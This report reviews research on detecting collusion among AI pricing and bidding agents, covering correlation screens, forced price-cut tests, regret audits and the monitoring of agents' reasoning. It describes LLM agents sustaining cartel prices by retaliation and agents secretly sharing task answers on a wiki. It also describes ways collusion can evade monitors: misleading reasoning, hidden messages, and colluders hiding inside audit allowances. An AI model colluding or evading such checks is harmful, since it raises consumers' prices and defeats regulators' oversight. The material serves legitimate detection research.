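| All six, with squares and combinations, checked on held-out rounds | +0.053 | +0.0001 |

*(Temperature 0.3; 60 pairs with the same model and 1,710 with different models.)*

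With the most thorough prediction, the 95% confidence interval for the same-model figure is +0.030 to +0.078. This figure is an average, and individual developers' figures varied widely, from −0.05 to +0.17.

Two copies of a model can produce this correlation because they have the same habits. Suppose a model bids $1 too much on half the orders and $1 too little on the rest, for reasons that the analyst's formula doesn't capture. Two firms use this model, and each agent's bids also vary randomly and independently with a standard deviation of $4.20. Their residuals will have a correlation of about

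1² ÷ (1² + 4.2²) = 0.05

although neither agent is responding to the other. If the random variation had a standard deviation of only $1, the correlation would be 0.5. The shared habit has the same effect as the shared subcontractor in Harrington's example, but the analyst may find it harder to discover, since firms seldom disclose which model they use.

This also explains why Xu and colleagues found that the same-model correlation tended to fall as temperature rose. With the most thorough prediction, it was +0.070 at a temperature of 0 and −0.008 at 1.0. But the estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval excluded zero only at a temperature of 0.3. All four providers in *Who Leads and Who Collects* used 1.0 as their default, so agents on default settings may show little or no such correlation.

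A correlation of 0.053 is also too small to detect easily in one pair, because it would take about 1,400 rounds to reach twice its standard error. Xu and colleagues had 200 rounds per temperature and could detect it only by averaging over many pairs.

Other studies have found much stronger correlations, even between different models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one dataset, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Xu and colleagues suggest that forecasting differs from bidding because it has a right answer that all competent models approach,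 while bidding leaves more room for individual strategy.

That may be only part of the explanation. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. After allowing for the gap between an asset's price and its true value, they found that the models' trades were positively correlated, more so for capable models, and that having the same provider made no significant difference. But the scenarios also varied recent trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. If the models reacted to those in similar ways, their trades would still be correlated. Xu and colleagues found that a small correlation between different models disappeared once they allowed for every feature.

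Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model, which removes some of the randomness that lowers correlations. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that different models always bid independently. Many of the models Xu and colleagues tested were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and stronger models may behave more alike.

Sharing a model doesn't always make agents act alike, either. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes agents that all used one model to trade cryptocurrency tokens with real money. They sometimes bought a token after other agents had, because each purchase raised the trading volume and momentum that later agents saw. Yet 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it. Their users had given them different strategies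 and settings, and they already held different tokens.

Learning programs can also become correlated without a shared model. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes earlier research in which pricing programs reached high prices because they happened to experiment with prices at similar times. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026), Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid describe telling coordination from correlation as the fundamental challenge in monitoring agents.

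### How correlated are honest bidders?

A screen can allow for innocent correlation by flagging only pairs of bidders whose bids have a correlation that is unusually high for honest bidders. Xu and colleagues estimated how high the threshold for flagging a pair would have to be in a real market, Ethereum's block auctions. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Builders assemble transactions into blocks and bid to have their block added to the record. The bids are public, and each bidder keeps the same identity across auctions.

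The researchers analysed 77,684 bids that 39 builders made over 24 days to find a threshold that only 5% of honest pairs would exceed. The threshold was +0.81 after they removed pairs known to belong to the same operator. It fell to +0.50 when they also removed pairs that submitted bids at almost the same time, which suggested shared equipment. If honest builders had been independent, a threshold of about 0.026 would have been enough with 20,000 rounds of data.

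More data did not help. Xu and colleagues calculated correlations for 55 pairs that had met in at least 3,000 auctions, using samples of different sizes. They also shuffled the data to see what correlations chance alone would produce.

| Auctions per pair | Level exceeded by 5% of pairs, shuffled data | Level exceeded by 5% of pairs, real data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.153 | 0.910 |
| 300 | 0.085 | 0.902 |
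| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.898 |
| 3,000 | 0.028 | 0.893 |

*(These pairs include some with the same operator.)*

A larger sample reduces the correlation that appears by chance, but most of the correlation between builders was real. If two honest builders' residuals have a true correlation of 0.6, the measured correlation might be from about 0.5 to 0.7 after 100 auctions. After 10,000, it will be very close to 0.6, but the extra data won't show what causes the correlation.

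Xu and colleagues also tried removing the five strongest patterns common to all the builders' bids. This lowered the 5% level only to about 0.83 and doubled the correlation that appeared by chance.

The "honest" pairs are a weak point in this measurement. The researchers had no evidence that these pairs were under common control, but nobody had confirmed that they weren't colluding. If some were, the threshold for honest builders should be lower. But some of the pairs that bid at the same time may have been genuine competitors, and if so, removing them made the lower figure of +0.50 too low.

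The builders do not run language models, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have argued for the link between the two halves of their study but not measured it. It would therefore be wrong to apply the Ethereum threshold to LLM agents. If every bidder in a market used a different model and the correlations were close to zero, as in their experiment, a much lower threshold might work. If several honest bidders used the same model, the threshold would have to be higher. A regulator would need to measure the correlation between honest bidders in each market, and measure it again when bidders changed models.

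### When the software protects a rival's profit

In Australia's electricity market, an economist was able to investigate what might explain the correlation. Large batteries there buy power when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, and their owners let specialised software make the bids. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, used public sources to identify which company's software ran 42 of the 52 batteries in the study. Tesla and Fluence supplied the software for about two-thirds of this group's capacity.

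Batteries in the same region tended to revise their bids at the same times if they used the same provider. After disclosure rules changed in July 2025, the average correlation was 0.35 between batteries with the same provider and 0.04 between those with different providers. Eschenbaum points out that this would happen even if the software maximised each owner's profit separately. Batteries with the same provider may rely on the same forecast, so they all raise their bids when it predicts a shortage.

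He therefore looked for evening periods when a battery didn't sell extra power, even though selling it would have earned its owner more money. Suppose the extra sale would have earned the owner $100, but would have lowered the market price and cost a rival owner with the same software $150. Not selling is a mistake if the software counts only the first owner's profit, but it makes sense if the software gives the rival's profit at least two-thirds as much weight as the first owner's.

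Eschenbaum estimated that this weight was close to one, meaning the software behaved as if both batteries belonged to the same firm. The effect appeared only where one provider ran more than roughly 30% of the battery capacity close to setting the price. He also tested 500 comparable groups of batteries that used other providers in place of those that shared one, and none explained the bids as well. He estimates that the conduct cost consumers about $5.5 million a year.

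This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but it required unusually good data. Eschenbaum could recalculate the market price after changing a single bid and estimate what each battery's stored energy was worth. He also had to build the list of software providers by hand. An analyst who knew only the batteries' owners would have treated them as independent competitors.

### Counting independent decision-makers

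In Ethereum's auctions, five pairs of identities submitted extremely similar bids, with correlations of up to 0.992, and took the lead from each other only 3–6% of the time. This resembles the Japanese auctions in which the runner-up almost never overtook the leader. A collusion screen would probably have flagged these pairs first, but each pair belonged to a single operator, and running two identities is lawful in this market.

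Xu and colleagues know of no behavioural test that separates such operators from conspirators, so they propose that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market. They did this for one day of auctions with the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration that adds up the squares of all the bidders' shares. They measured a bidder's share by how often it held the highest bid. If *n* bidders have equal shares, the index is 1 ÷ *n*, so dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal bidders that would produce the same concentration.

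| How the bidders were grouped | Number of groups | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each identity separately | 40 | 0.066 | 15.3 |
| By known operator | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| By known operator and similar bidding | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

The market looked far less competitive once the researchers grouped identities by operator. They could do this without deciding whether anyone had colluded, but the grouping would not reveal collusion between separate operators.

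Counting also depends on good records of who runs each identity. The two sources of labels covered only 24 of 48 builders on the day studied, and one source could identify only builders that had won an auction. Grouping builders by similar bidding was an unreliable substitute. At one setting, it split one operator's five identities and merged two different operators. At another, it found 96% of the known same-operator pairs but appeared to flag 5.4% of the others wrongly. At those rates, there would be about 60 wrong flags and 23 correct ones among all 1,128 pairs of builders, although some of the apparent mistakes might be pairs whose shared operator nobody had identified.

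For AI agents, it isn't obvious what to count. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a formula for the number of independent agents that would be as informative as *N* correlated ones:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × average correlation)

Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about common misconceptions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.70. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to only 1.4 independent agents, and a thousand copies would be equivalent to about the same number. Ten agents with correlations typical of different models are equivalent to 2.2. Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets should monitor the equivalent number of independent agents and consider requiring traders to disclose which model they use.

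Xu and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.053 between the residuals of agents running the same model. With that correlation, the same formula gives an effective number of 6.8 for ten agents. Counting all copies of a model as one decision-maker would be almost right for the question-answerers but badly wrong for the bidders, so a regulator would have to measure how similarly the agents behave at the task in question. Even if the effective number were low, the regulator would know only that the agents tend to act alike, not that they act together for their benefit.

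### Who is the player when agents can be copied?

Poker sites and competition authorities assume that an account or company remains the same player over time. But an AI agent's owner can copy it, change its instructions, erase its memory or switch it to another model, usually with little effort. Idowu and colleagues ask at what point a modified agent becomes a new one. For example, the developer of a banned agent could change 1% of its model's parameters and re-enter it with a clean record.

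What to record about an agent depends on how the record will be used. To exclude a colluder or add up a group's market share, a platform needs to know which person or company controls the agents. To explain correlated bids, an analyst needs to know which agents use the same model or software provider. When agents have learned to collude with each other, their memory can matter more than either. Cahyono's colluding pairs stopped colluding when both agents lost their memories, even though each still ran on the same model. An account name doesn't show who controls an agent, which model or provider it uses, or what it remembers.

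As in poker, frequent changes of account would also defeat tests that need long records, unless the platform verified who controlled each account.

Some measures against collusion would make long records harder to collect. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents names that change over time, so that they can't form lasting partnerships. That would also prevent outsiders from testing the same pair over many rounds, although the platform could keep a private list of which agent used each name.

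A real case shows the effect of unclear identities. In mid-2026, agents that described themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki to pass each other answers to their tasks, posting under more than 3,700 names. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested whether different agents tended to edit the same page at around the same time, comparing the edits with the same edits after the names had been shuffled at random. The first test found coordination, but only because the program had already discarded every pair of edits with the same name. The corrected test found the opposite, that edits close together in time came from the same name more often than chance would predict.

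The agents' own posts showed that they were cooperating, so the test result was a false negative for coordination. Agents can cooperate without being active at the same time by leaving messages for others to read later. The test also treated each name as a separate agent, so cooperation among agents sharing a name would have looked like one agent's activity, and one agent using several names would have looked like a group cooperating.

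### Screening negotiations

Negotiating agents exchange text, and their deals rarely have the same terms. Suppose one supplier's agent offers to fill an order for $10,000 with delivery in two weeks, and another offers $9,700 with delivery in five weeks. If each week of delay costs the buyer $100, the offers are equally good, but an analyst who compared only the prices would see a $300 difference.

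A screen could predict each supplier's final price from the quantity, quality, delivery date and other terms, then test whether two suppliers' residuals are correlated. But anything the prediction left out, such as an unusually demanding customer, would affect both suppliers and make them look coordinated. Data would often be scarce as well. If two suppliers had competed for 50 of the same contracts, the correlation between their residuals would have to be about 0.28 to reach twice its standard error, more than five times the average Xu and colleagues found for agents with the same model.

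Besides the final price, an analyst could record an agent's opening offer, how much it conceded after each reply, and when it walked away. It would be suspicious if a supplier's agent usually made concessions when a rival was competing for the contract, but walked away early whenever the rival was one particular firm. The analyst would have to compare negotiations with similar customers, because an agent may also walk away when it has no spare capacity.

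If buyers scored each final offer on all its terms before choosing, analysts could check whether the current supplier won nearly all the contracts where two offers scored almost the same, as Chassang and Kawai did with close bids in the Ohio milk auctions. But the same pattern could appear if buyers preferred a familiar supplier for reasons the score left out.

The text of agents' offers could also contain evidence of collusion. Idowu and colleagues cite research that screens firms' public statements for signals to competitors, and a similar program could search agents' offers for remarks about a rival's prices or customers. Similar wording would be much weaker evidence, since two agents may use the same phrases just because they run on the same model. A fair comparison would need offers from unrelated firms that use that model. Idowu and colleagues also warn that language models may be able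 to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which a program that checks only the surface meaning would miss.

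## Can tests that use direct access to the agents do better?

The owner of an AI agent can often copy it, rerun it from an earlier point, and check what it would have done if another agent had acted differently. A poker site can see every hole card, but it can't rerun a hand this way because human players would remember the first deal. With many language models, the owner can also read the reasoning the agent wrote before acting.

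### Forcing a price cut in a copied market

If no seller cuts its price, the market's records can't show whether the other sellers would punish a cut, so they can't show whether high prices come from collusion or from bad pricing.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, therefore made the price cuts themselves. They let two agents play in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used, then copied the market and both agents, including their memories. One copy continued unchanged. In the other, they lowered one agent's price for a single round, then let both agents carry on. The copies were identical until the cut, so comparing them shows what the cut changed.

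LLM agents can give different answers to the same prompt, so both copies also used the same random numbers. When the researchers ran two copies without a cut, the answers matched 94–98% of the time on their own servers but only 23–45% through OpenAI's service, which does not guarantee repeatable answers. These mismatches made the estimates less precise but did not bias them.

Suppose both agents charge $1.81 and the researchers force one of them to cut its price by 10%, to $1.63. In the next round, the rival still charges $1.81 in the unchanged copy. If it charges $1.63 in the copy with the forced cut, it has matched the cut in full, so its response is 1.

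A smaller response may not be punishment, because when one seller cuts its price, the other's most profitable price falls too. Even a seller that maximizes only its current-round profit would lower its own price by 29% to 44% of the cut, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. At $1.81, it would lower its price by 43% of the cut, or about 8 cents, to $1.73.

The demand formula shows how much the response affects the profit of the seller that cut its price. The table assumes that this seller returns to $1.81 after one round, that the rival does so a round later, and that profit in the next round is worth 95% as much as profit now.

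| Rival's price in the next round | Gain in the round of the cut | Loss in the next round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.81 (ignores the cut) | 0.039 | 0 | +0.039 |
| $1.73 (maximises current profit) | 0.039 | 0.042 | about 0 |
| $1.63 (matches the cut) | 0.039 | 0.098 | −0.054 |

*(Dollars per potential buyer.)*

Tran and Yu checked the method on agents whose behaviour they already knew. They told one pair of LLM agents to hold the monopoly price and to answer any cut with a round at the competitive price. When one of these agents cut its price from $1.925 to about $1.66, the other dropped to $1.473, a response of 1.72. For comparison, they ran agents told that only the current round's profit counted. Those agents had no reason to punish a price cut, so any response from them showed how strongly agents might respond without colluding.

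### Which high prices were enforced?

When one seller was forced to cut its price, the Q-learners in this market responded by cutting theirs 1.3 times as much, and the seller that cut first lost money. Retaliation therefore enforced their high prices, as Calvano and colleagues had found.

Tran and Yu also tested nine language models that acted on a prompt, without training in the market. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. The table gives results for some of the agents, using a price index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

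| Sellers | Price index | Price index with all amounts multiplied by ten | Response to a forced cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.73 | not given | 1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 | not given | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

*(The forced cut was 10% for GPT-5.2. For the others, it was a cut to the most profitable price for one round.)*

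An investigator who looked only at prices would have ranked Qwen3-32B, Phi-4 and Mistral-7B as more collusive than the Q-learners. But Phi-4 and Mistral-7B hardly reacted when a rival undercut them. Qwen3-32B reacted slightly more than a seller maximising current profit would. Its reaction was almost as strong (0.48) when it was told that only the current round counted, so it was probably following the rival's price out of habit.

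The third column of the table shows the results of another check, in which Tran and Yu multiplied every cost, price and buyer's valuation by ten, as if the market had switched to a currency worth a tenth as much. This doesn't change what a seller should do, so agents that were competing or colluding by calculation would keep the same price index. The index changed in six of the seven tests that used the researchers' own prompt, which suggests that the agents were relying on rules tied to particular numbers.

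A small model that Tran and Yu trained against copies of itself learned such a rule. It charged its cost plus 50 cents, close to the competitive markup of 47 cents. When the cost rose from $1 to $10, it charged $10.50, because it had learned a fixed markup that happened to suit the original currency. The competitive price was now $14.73, so the model's price index fell from 0.06 to −0.94.

GPT-5.2 matched 10% price cuts almost exactly, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have cut its price by only 0.37 times as much. This did not reliably raise its profits. Only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and its average profits were 1.14 times the competitive level, a difference that could have been chance. In one of those two sessions, both sellers charged $1.81, and one agent wrote in its notes that its aim was "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium".

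The researchers reran that session with the same prices and notes but told the agents that only the current round's profit mattered. The response to a price cut fell to 0.40, about how much a seller would respond for its immediate benefit. The notes still contained the rule to match cuts, but the agents followed it only when future profits counted, so the written rule alone did not cause the matching.

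Records of ordinary play would have been a poor substitute for these tests. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4's prices tended to follow its rival's previous price, and took this as evidence of punishment. Tran and Yu found a stronger link between a model's prices and its rival's previous price in gpt-oss-20b, an open model, when it was told to ignore the future and so had no reason to punish.

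### The same profits with and without punishment

Two versions of the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B, are the clearest example of what prices can fail to reveal. Tran and Yu trained both by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned more. One version trained against a program that always copied the model's previous price. The other trained against a program that undercut the monopoly price in about half the rounds unless a costly price war deterred it.

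Each version then played against a copy of itself. Both pairs charged $2.00, twice their cost, and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the pair that had trained against the copying program, neither agent responded to a 10% price cut by the other, and the agent that cut its price gained 0.39 of a round's competitive profit. These agents had learned not to undercut but had never learned to punish a rival that did. In the other pair, the rival matched the cut, and the agent that made it lost 0.18 of a round's competitive profit.

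The second result was fragile. Only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting program produced pairs that kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable. Even those pairs did not deter small cuts, because $2.00 was above the monopoly price and a cut of up to 5% was profitable even if the rival matched it. The agents had also learned to match cuts because copying the undercutting program's last price was profitable during training, not in order to support a cartel.

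Something similar happened with Q-learners in a simulated financial market, where traders collude by placing smaller orders than they would under competition. The Q-learners held back 86% as much as a perfect cartel would, but a trader that placed a larger order gained because its rivals never reacted. During training, random price movements had made large orders look bad, so the programs had stopped trying them. A screen based on order sizes would have wrongly flagged them as colluding.

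### What a forced cut can miss

A test that uses only one size of price cut can give the wrong answer. The pairs that matched cuts appeared to have no enforcement after a 5% cut, but appeared to have it after a 20% cut. A one-round test would also miss an agent that punishes only repeated cuts.

The starting point of a test also matters. Tran and Yu taught some agents to wage price wars by forcing them to do so during training. In three of four runs, the agents later waged war only in situations similar to those used in the training, such as early in a session. At their usual price of $2.00, they matched a price cut only once, so an auditor who tested them only at that price would not have seen the price war.

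A strong response also may not be aimed at undercutting. When a rival raised its price, the Q-learners cut theirs by about as much as when a rival cut its price. They seem to have been reacting to any departure from the usual prices. This still makes undercutting unprofitable, which is why Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement whatever rule produces it.

The size of the response to a forced price cut is a more reliable sign of collusion than whether the cut is profitable. In the rerun where GPT-5.2 ignored the future, forced cuts lost about as much as they did when it punished them, partly because the seller that made the cut also changed its own later prices. The researchers therefore relied mainly on the response when testing agents that act on a prompt.

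An auditor may be unable to copy a deployed agent along with its market. The auditor would then have to build an artificial market, where the agent might behave differently. Lee and Park warn that probing an agent with hypothetical moves by competitors may fail if the agent detects the probe and adapts.

### Regret audits

Another kind of audit uses the seller's own records from the real market. It measures regret, which is the extra profit the seller could have made by charging different prices. A competitive seller chooses its best response to the market, so its regret should be close to zero. A seller in a cartel has high regret because it passes up the immediate profit from undercutting.

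Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that the law could require pricing programs to keep showing that their regret is low. They prefer real records to laboratory tests partly because of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during official tests. Their measure, called calibrated regret, is

regret = the highest possible average of [(new price − cost) × sales at the new price − (actual price − cost) × actual sales]

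The average is over all rounds. The new prices must follow a fixed rule, such as "whenever you charged 0.60, charge 0.50 instead". The rule can replace each of the seller's prices with a different one.

In an example market, two sellers each offer one product to a single buyer per round, who values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or buys nothing if both prices are above the values. Seller 1's cost is 0.10 and Seller 2's is 0.20. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but the sellers charge 0.60 and 0.65. The table shows what Seller 1 would earn per round at different prices if Seller 2 stayed at 0.65.

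| Seller 1's price | Chance of a sale | Profit if its cost is 0.10 | Profit if its cost is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 43.9% | 0.1755 | 0.0878 |
| 0.55 | 38.9% | 0.1749 | 0.0972 |
| 0.60 | 33.9% | 0.1694 | 0.1016 |
| 0.65 | 28.9% | 0.1588 | 0.1011 |

With its true cost of 0.10, Seller 1 would have earned 0.006 more per round by pricing at 0.50 instead of 0.60, so its regret is 0.006. If its cost were 0.30, then 0.60 would be the most profitable price in the table and its regret would be zero.

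The auditor may not know the seller's cost, so the audit uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulated this market with Q-learners that knew their true costs, and most runs ended at 0.60 and 0.65. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 with its true cost but 0.003 with a cost of 0.30. If the limit were 0.006, seller 1 would pass as long as the auditor considered 0.30 plausible. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in the market and requiring outside suppliers of pricing software to log the costs that sellers enter.

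### Why the replacement rule matters

A simpler audit would compare the seller's profit with what it could have earned by charging one price throughout. This audit can miss collusion if the seller knows something about its buyers. In an example from the 2024 paper, Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as Seller 2.

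Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per round this way, slightly more than the 0.177 it would earn by always charging the best single price, so it would pass the simpler audit. But it would have earned about 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 every time it actually charged 0.66. Calibrated regret includes this missed profit. The 2025 paper shows that some collusion can pass the simpler audit even when neither seller has private information.

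### The data a regret audit needs

An auditor can see how much the seller sold at the price it charged, but not how much it would have sold at another price. The 2024 audit solves this by making the program try every price at random from time to time. The program records the probability of each price, the price it charged and the resulting sales. If it charges 0.50 in 1% of rounds, the auditor counts each sale in those rounds 100 times. The estimate is right on average, but it can be far off when there are few such rounds.

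The audit therefore adds a margin of error to the estimated regret, and a seller with too little data fails. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

rounds = 2 × ln(2k² ÷ α) × (k × highest price ÷ r)² × (1 ÷ π + 1)²

Here *k* is the number of possible prices, α is the accepted chance of error, and π is the lowest probability the program assigns to any price. The test should pass a seller with regret of at most *r* and fail one with regret of at least 2*r*.

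Suppose there are 19 prices up to 0.95, as in the simulation, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of error. If *r* is 0.003 and the program charges each price at least 1% of the time, the formula requires about 7 trillion rounds. The program would also have to choose its price at random in 19% of rounds, which could be expensive. Reducing that share to 1.9% would raise the requirement to about 700 trillion rounds.

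The formula covers the worst case, so less data might often be enough, but a shop that makes a few hundred sales a day is unlikely ever to collect enough. Hartline and colleagues think the method is better suited to online markets with very frequent transactions, and they leave reducing its data needs as an open problem.

The 2025 version no longer requires a program to try every price. Under that requirement, a competitive seller that charges 2.99 but never 3.00 would fail. For an untried price, the auditor now assumes the highest sales that the records allow. A price rise never increases sales in this model, so 3.00 would have sold at most as much as 2.99, and assuming it sold that much adds little to the seller's regret.

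This does not help an LLM agent that charges $1.81 in every round. Because the agent has never tried a lower price, the auditor has to assume that it might have sold to every buyer at one, so the agent fails the test whether or not it is colluding. An auditor could rerun the model to see how likely it was to choose other prices, but this would not show how much the agent would have sold at those prices. To find that out, the agent would have to try them in the real market.

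Hartline and colleagues accept that programs which price badly will also fail the audit, but argue that this matters little because good pricing programs are available and a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use a bad one. A regulator that wants to stop high prices may be satisfied with that. But the audit can't replace a forced price cut as a test of collusion, because Tran and Yu's two pairs that charged $2.00 would have had almost the same regret, although only one pair punished undercutting.

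### Honest mistakes leave regret too

Real bidders sometimes miss the best bid, so an auditor has to allow some regret. Suppose an item is worth $100 to a bidder, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. The best bid is $50, which earns an average of $25. A bidder that randomly bids $45 or $55 earns an average of $24.75, so its regret is 25 cents. A second bidder that randomly bids $40 or $60 has a regret of $1, so an auditor who wants to pass it has to allow at least that much.

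Xu and colleagues argue that colluders can hide within this allowance. For example, two bidders might each bid $45 half the time and $55 half the time. The higher bid averages $52.50 if they choose independently but only $50 if they always choose the same amount, so the seller receives less when they match. Each bidder's own record contains the same mix of bids in both cases.

Matching their bids in this way leaves the bidders some regret, because each could earn more by adjusting its bid to what it knows about the other's. But in simulations by Xu and colleagues, their regret was no higher than that of honest bidders whose bids varied by the same amount. An audit lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would also pass the colluders, though a test for correlated bids could still catch them.

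The argument depends on honest bidders making such errors. If their bids instead vary because they have good information that the auditor lacks, the variation may produce little regret, and the auditor could set a stricter limit. Xu and colleagues checked that colluders' regret is never higher than honest bidders' in simulations with different numbers of bidders, amounts of noise and distributions of values, but they have not proved it in general.

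### Reading what the agents write

An auditor who can read an agent's reasoning might hope to find an intention to collude. Lee and Park tested how much such reasoning reveals by asking nine models to reason step by step before setting each price. They then compared the reasoning with the prices in two ways.

Lee and Park compared the causes the model mentioned with its behaviour. For example, if the model wrote that it was responding to its rival's price, they checked whether changes in the rival's price helped predict the model's own price. They combined the results into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the stated causes matched the behaviour exactly. They also compared the model's stated attitude, such as cooperative or competitive, with its pricing.

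| Model | Profit index, two sellers | Profit index, three sellers | Match between stated causes and behaviour, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

The accuracy of a model's explanations was a poor guide to its profits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1 8B had almost the same accuracy score, but one earned nearly as much as a monopoly would and the other earned far less than it would have under competition. GPT-5 described the causes of its prices most accurately, and its profit was still well above the competitive level. An auditor who used misleading explanations to decide which models to investigate would have given GPT-5 low priority.

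The stated attitudes were more useful for some models. The Claude models' reasoning contained statements of intent to cooperate, and their prices matched, so a reader could have noticed the cooperation. But Mistral 7B also earned slightly more than the competitive profit, and its reasoning contained no cooperative language. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the reasoning cannot be a safeguard by itself.

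Their paper's title goes further and says that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion", which the results for the Claude models don't support. The study also measured collusion by profit and did not force any price cuts, so it doesn't show which models would have punished a rival for cutting its price. And it counted a price as cooperative if that price was clearly above the rival's previous one, but a seller might choose such a price for many other reasons.

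Tran and Yu's experiments test threats better, because they compare what agents wrote with how they responded to price cuts. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did punish cuts. Some open models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated. Flagging every agent that wrote about price wars would therefore have caught GPT-5.2, the only agent that punished cuts, along with several that didn't.

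Messages between agents could be just as misleading. When Tran and Yu let two Qwen3-8B traders message each other, the traders proposed acting together in about 80% of the messages that could have involved a trade. One message read, "Let's coordinate on buying." But the traders lost money, and they placed much larger orders than competition would produce, whereas a cartel would place smaller ones. Neither trader threatened punishment in its messages or responded when the researchers forced the other to change its order.

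### What the tests cost and who can run them

| Test | What the auditor needs | Main cost | Possible without the firm's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced price cut | A copy of the agent, its instructions and memory, and a realistic market | About as many model calls as the original run | Only in a less precise form, by changing prices in real markets |
| Regret audit | The seller's prices, their probabilities, its sales and a range of plausible costs | Very large amounts of data and some deliberately poor prices | No, unless a platform already holds the records |
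| Reading the reasoning | The text written before each decision | Small if another model does the reading | No, unless the model's provider supplies it |

Forced cuts are cheap for a researcher with full access. All of Tran and Yu's work with GPT-5.2, including the original runs and repeat tests, cost $109. Having another model label 4,650 notes and pieces of reasoning from their traders cost $3. Building a realistic copy of a real market would probably cost much more, since the auditor would have to estimate how customers respond to prices.

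A firm can test its own agent before using it. To measure the agent's first response to a rival's price cut, the firm needs to copy only that agent and show it a history that ends with the cut. A regulator could run the same test with the firm's records and access to the same model. Tran and Yu rebuilt two GPT-5.2 sessions from saved prices and notes, so the test can be run after the market has run, as long as the firm keeps those records and the developer keeps the model available.

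If an agent can't be copied, Tran and Yu suggest forcing a price change in some markets and comparing them with similar markets where the price stays the same. For example, a petrol company could cut its price in ten towns but not in ten comparable ones, then compare how a rival's software responds. The company making the cuts would have to cooperate, but the rival would not. The results would be less precise because no two towns are identical, and the cuts would cost the company money.

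A regret audit doesn't require the program's code or the rivals' records. An online marketplace might already have a seller's prices and sales, but the seller's software would usually have to record the probability of each price. Hartline and colleagues suggest that marketplaces such as Airbnb and eBay may want to recommend only pricing programs that don't collude, to avoid accusations of price fixing.

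Even a cooperative firm may not be able to hand over its agent's reasoning. OpenAI hides the reasoning of some of its models, so Tran and Yu could read only the notes that agents using those models wrote for later rounds. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) points out that regulation determines what information an authority can obtain. Broader access to code, training data and price histories would make collusion easier to detect, but firms would have to reveal more business secrets.

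## What can be done with a flag when there was no agreement?

A poker site can close an account under its own terms, as PokerStars did with 38 accounts in the Double or Nothing case, without first proving anything in court. A competition authority usually has to prove that firms agreed to collude before it can fine them, and a screen only helps it decide where to look for proof. If AI agents have learned to keep prices high by watching each other, there may be no agreement to prove.

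### How a flag becomes a case

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Collusion Detection in Public Procurement Using Computational Methods* (2022) describes Bid Viewer, a program that screens tenders and flags suspicious ones, along with the companies involved. Staff inspect the flags before the authority decides whether to open a traditional case.

Bid Viewer combines measures such as the coefficient of variation with classifiers trained on known cartels in Brazil, Switzerland and the United States. It also looks for firms that avoid each other. In one set of 7,800 bids made over ten years, two major companies never entered the same tender.

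Another check compares the number of tenders a firm wins with the number it could expect to win, given how many it enters and how many rivals it faces in each. A firm that enters 40 tenders with four bidders each should win about ten if all the bidders are equally strong. If it wins only two, it may be submitting cover bids. But the Danish authority points out that rivals may have lower costs, or that the firm may be bidding to get onto the buyer's list for the next round. The inspection is meant to find such explanations before anyone opens a case.

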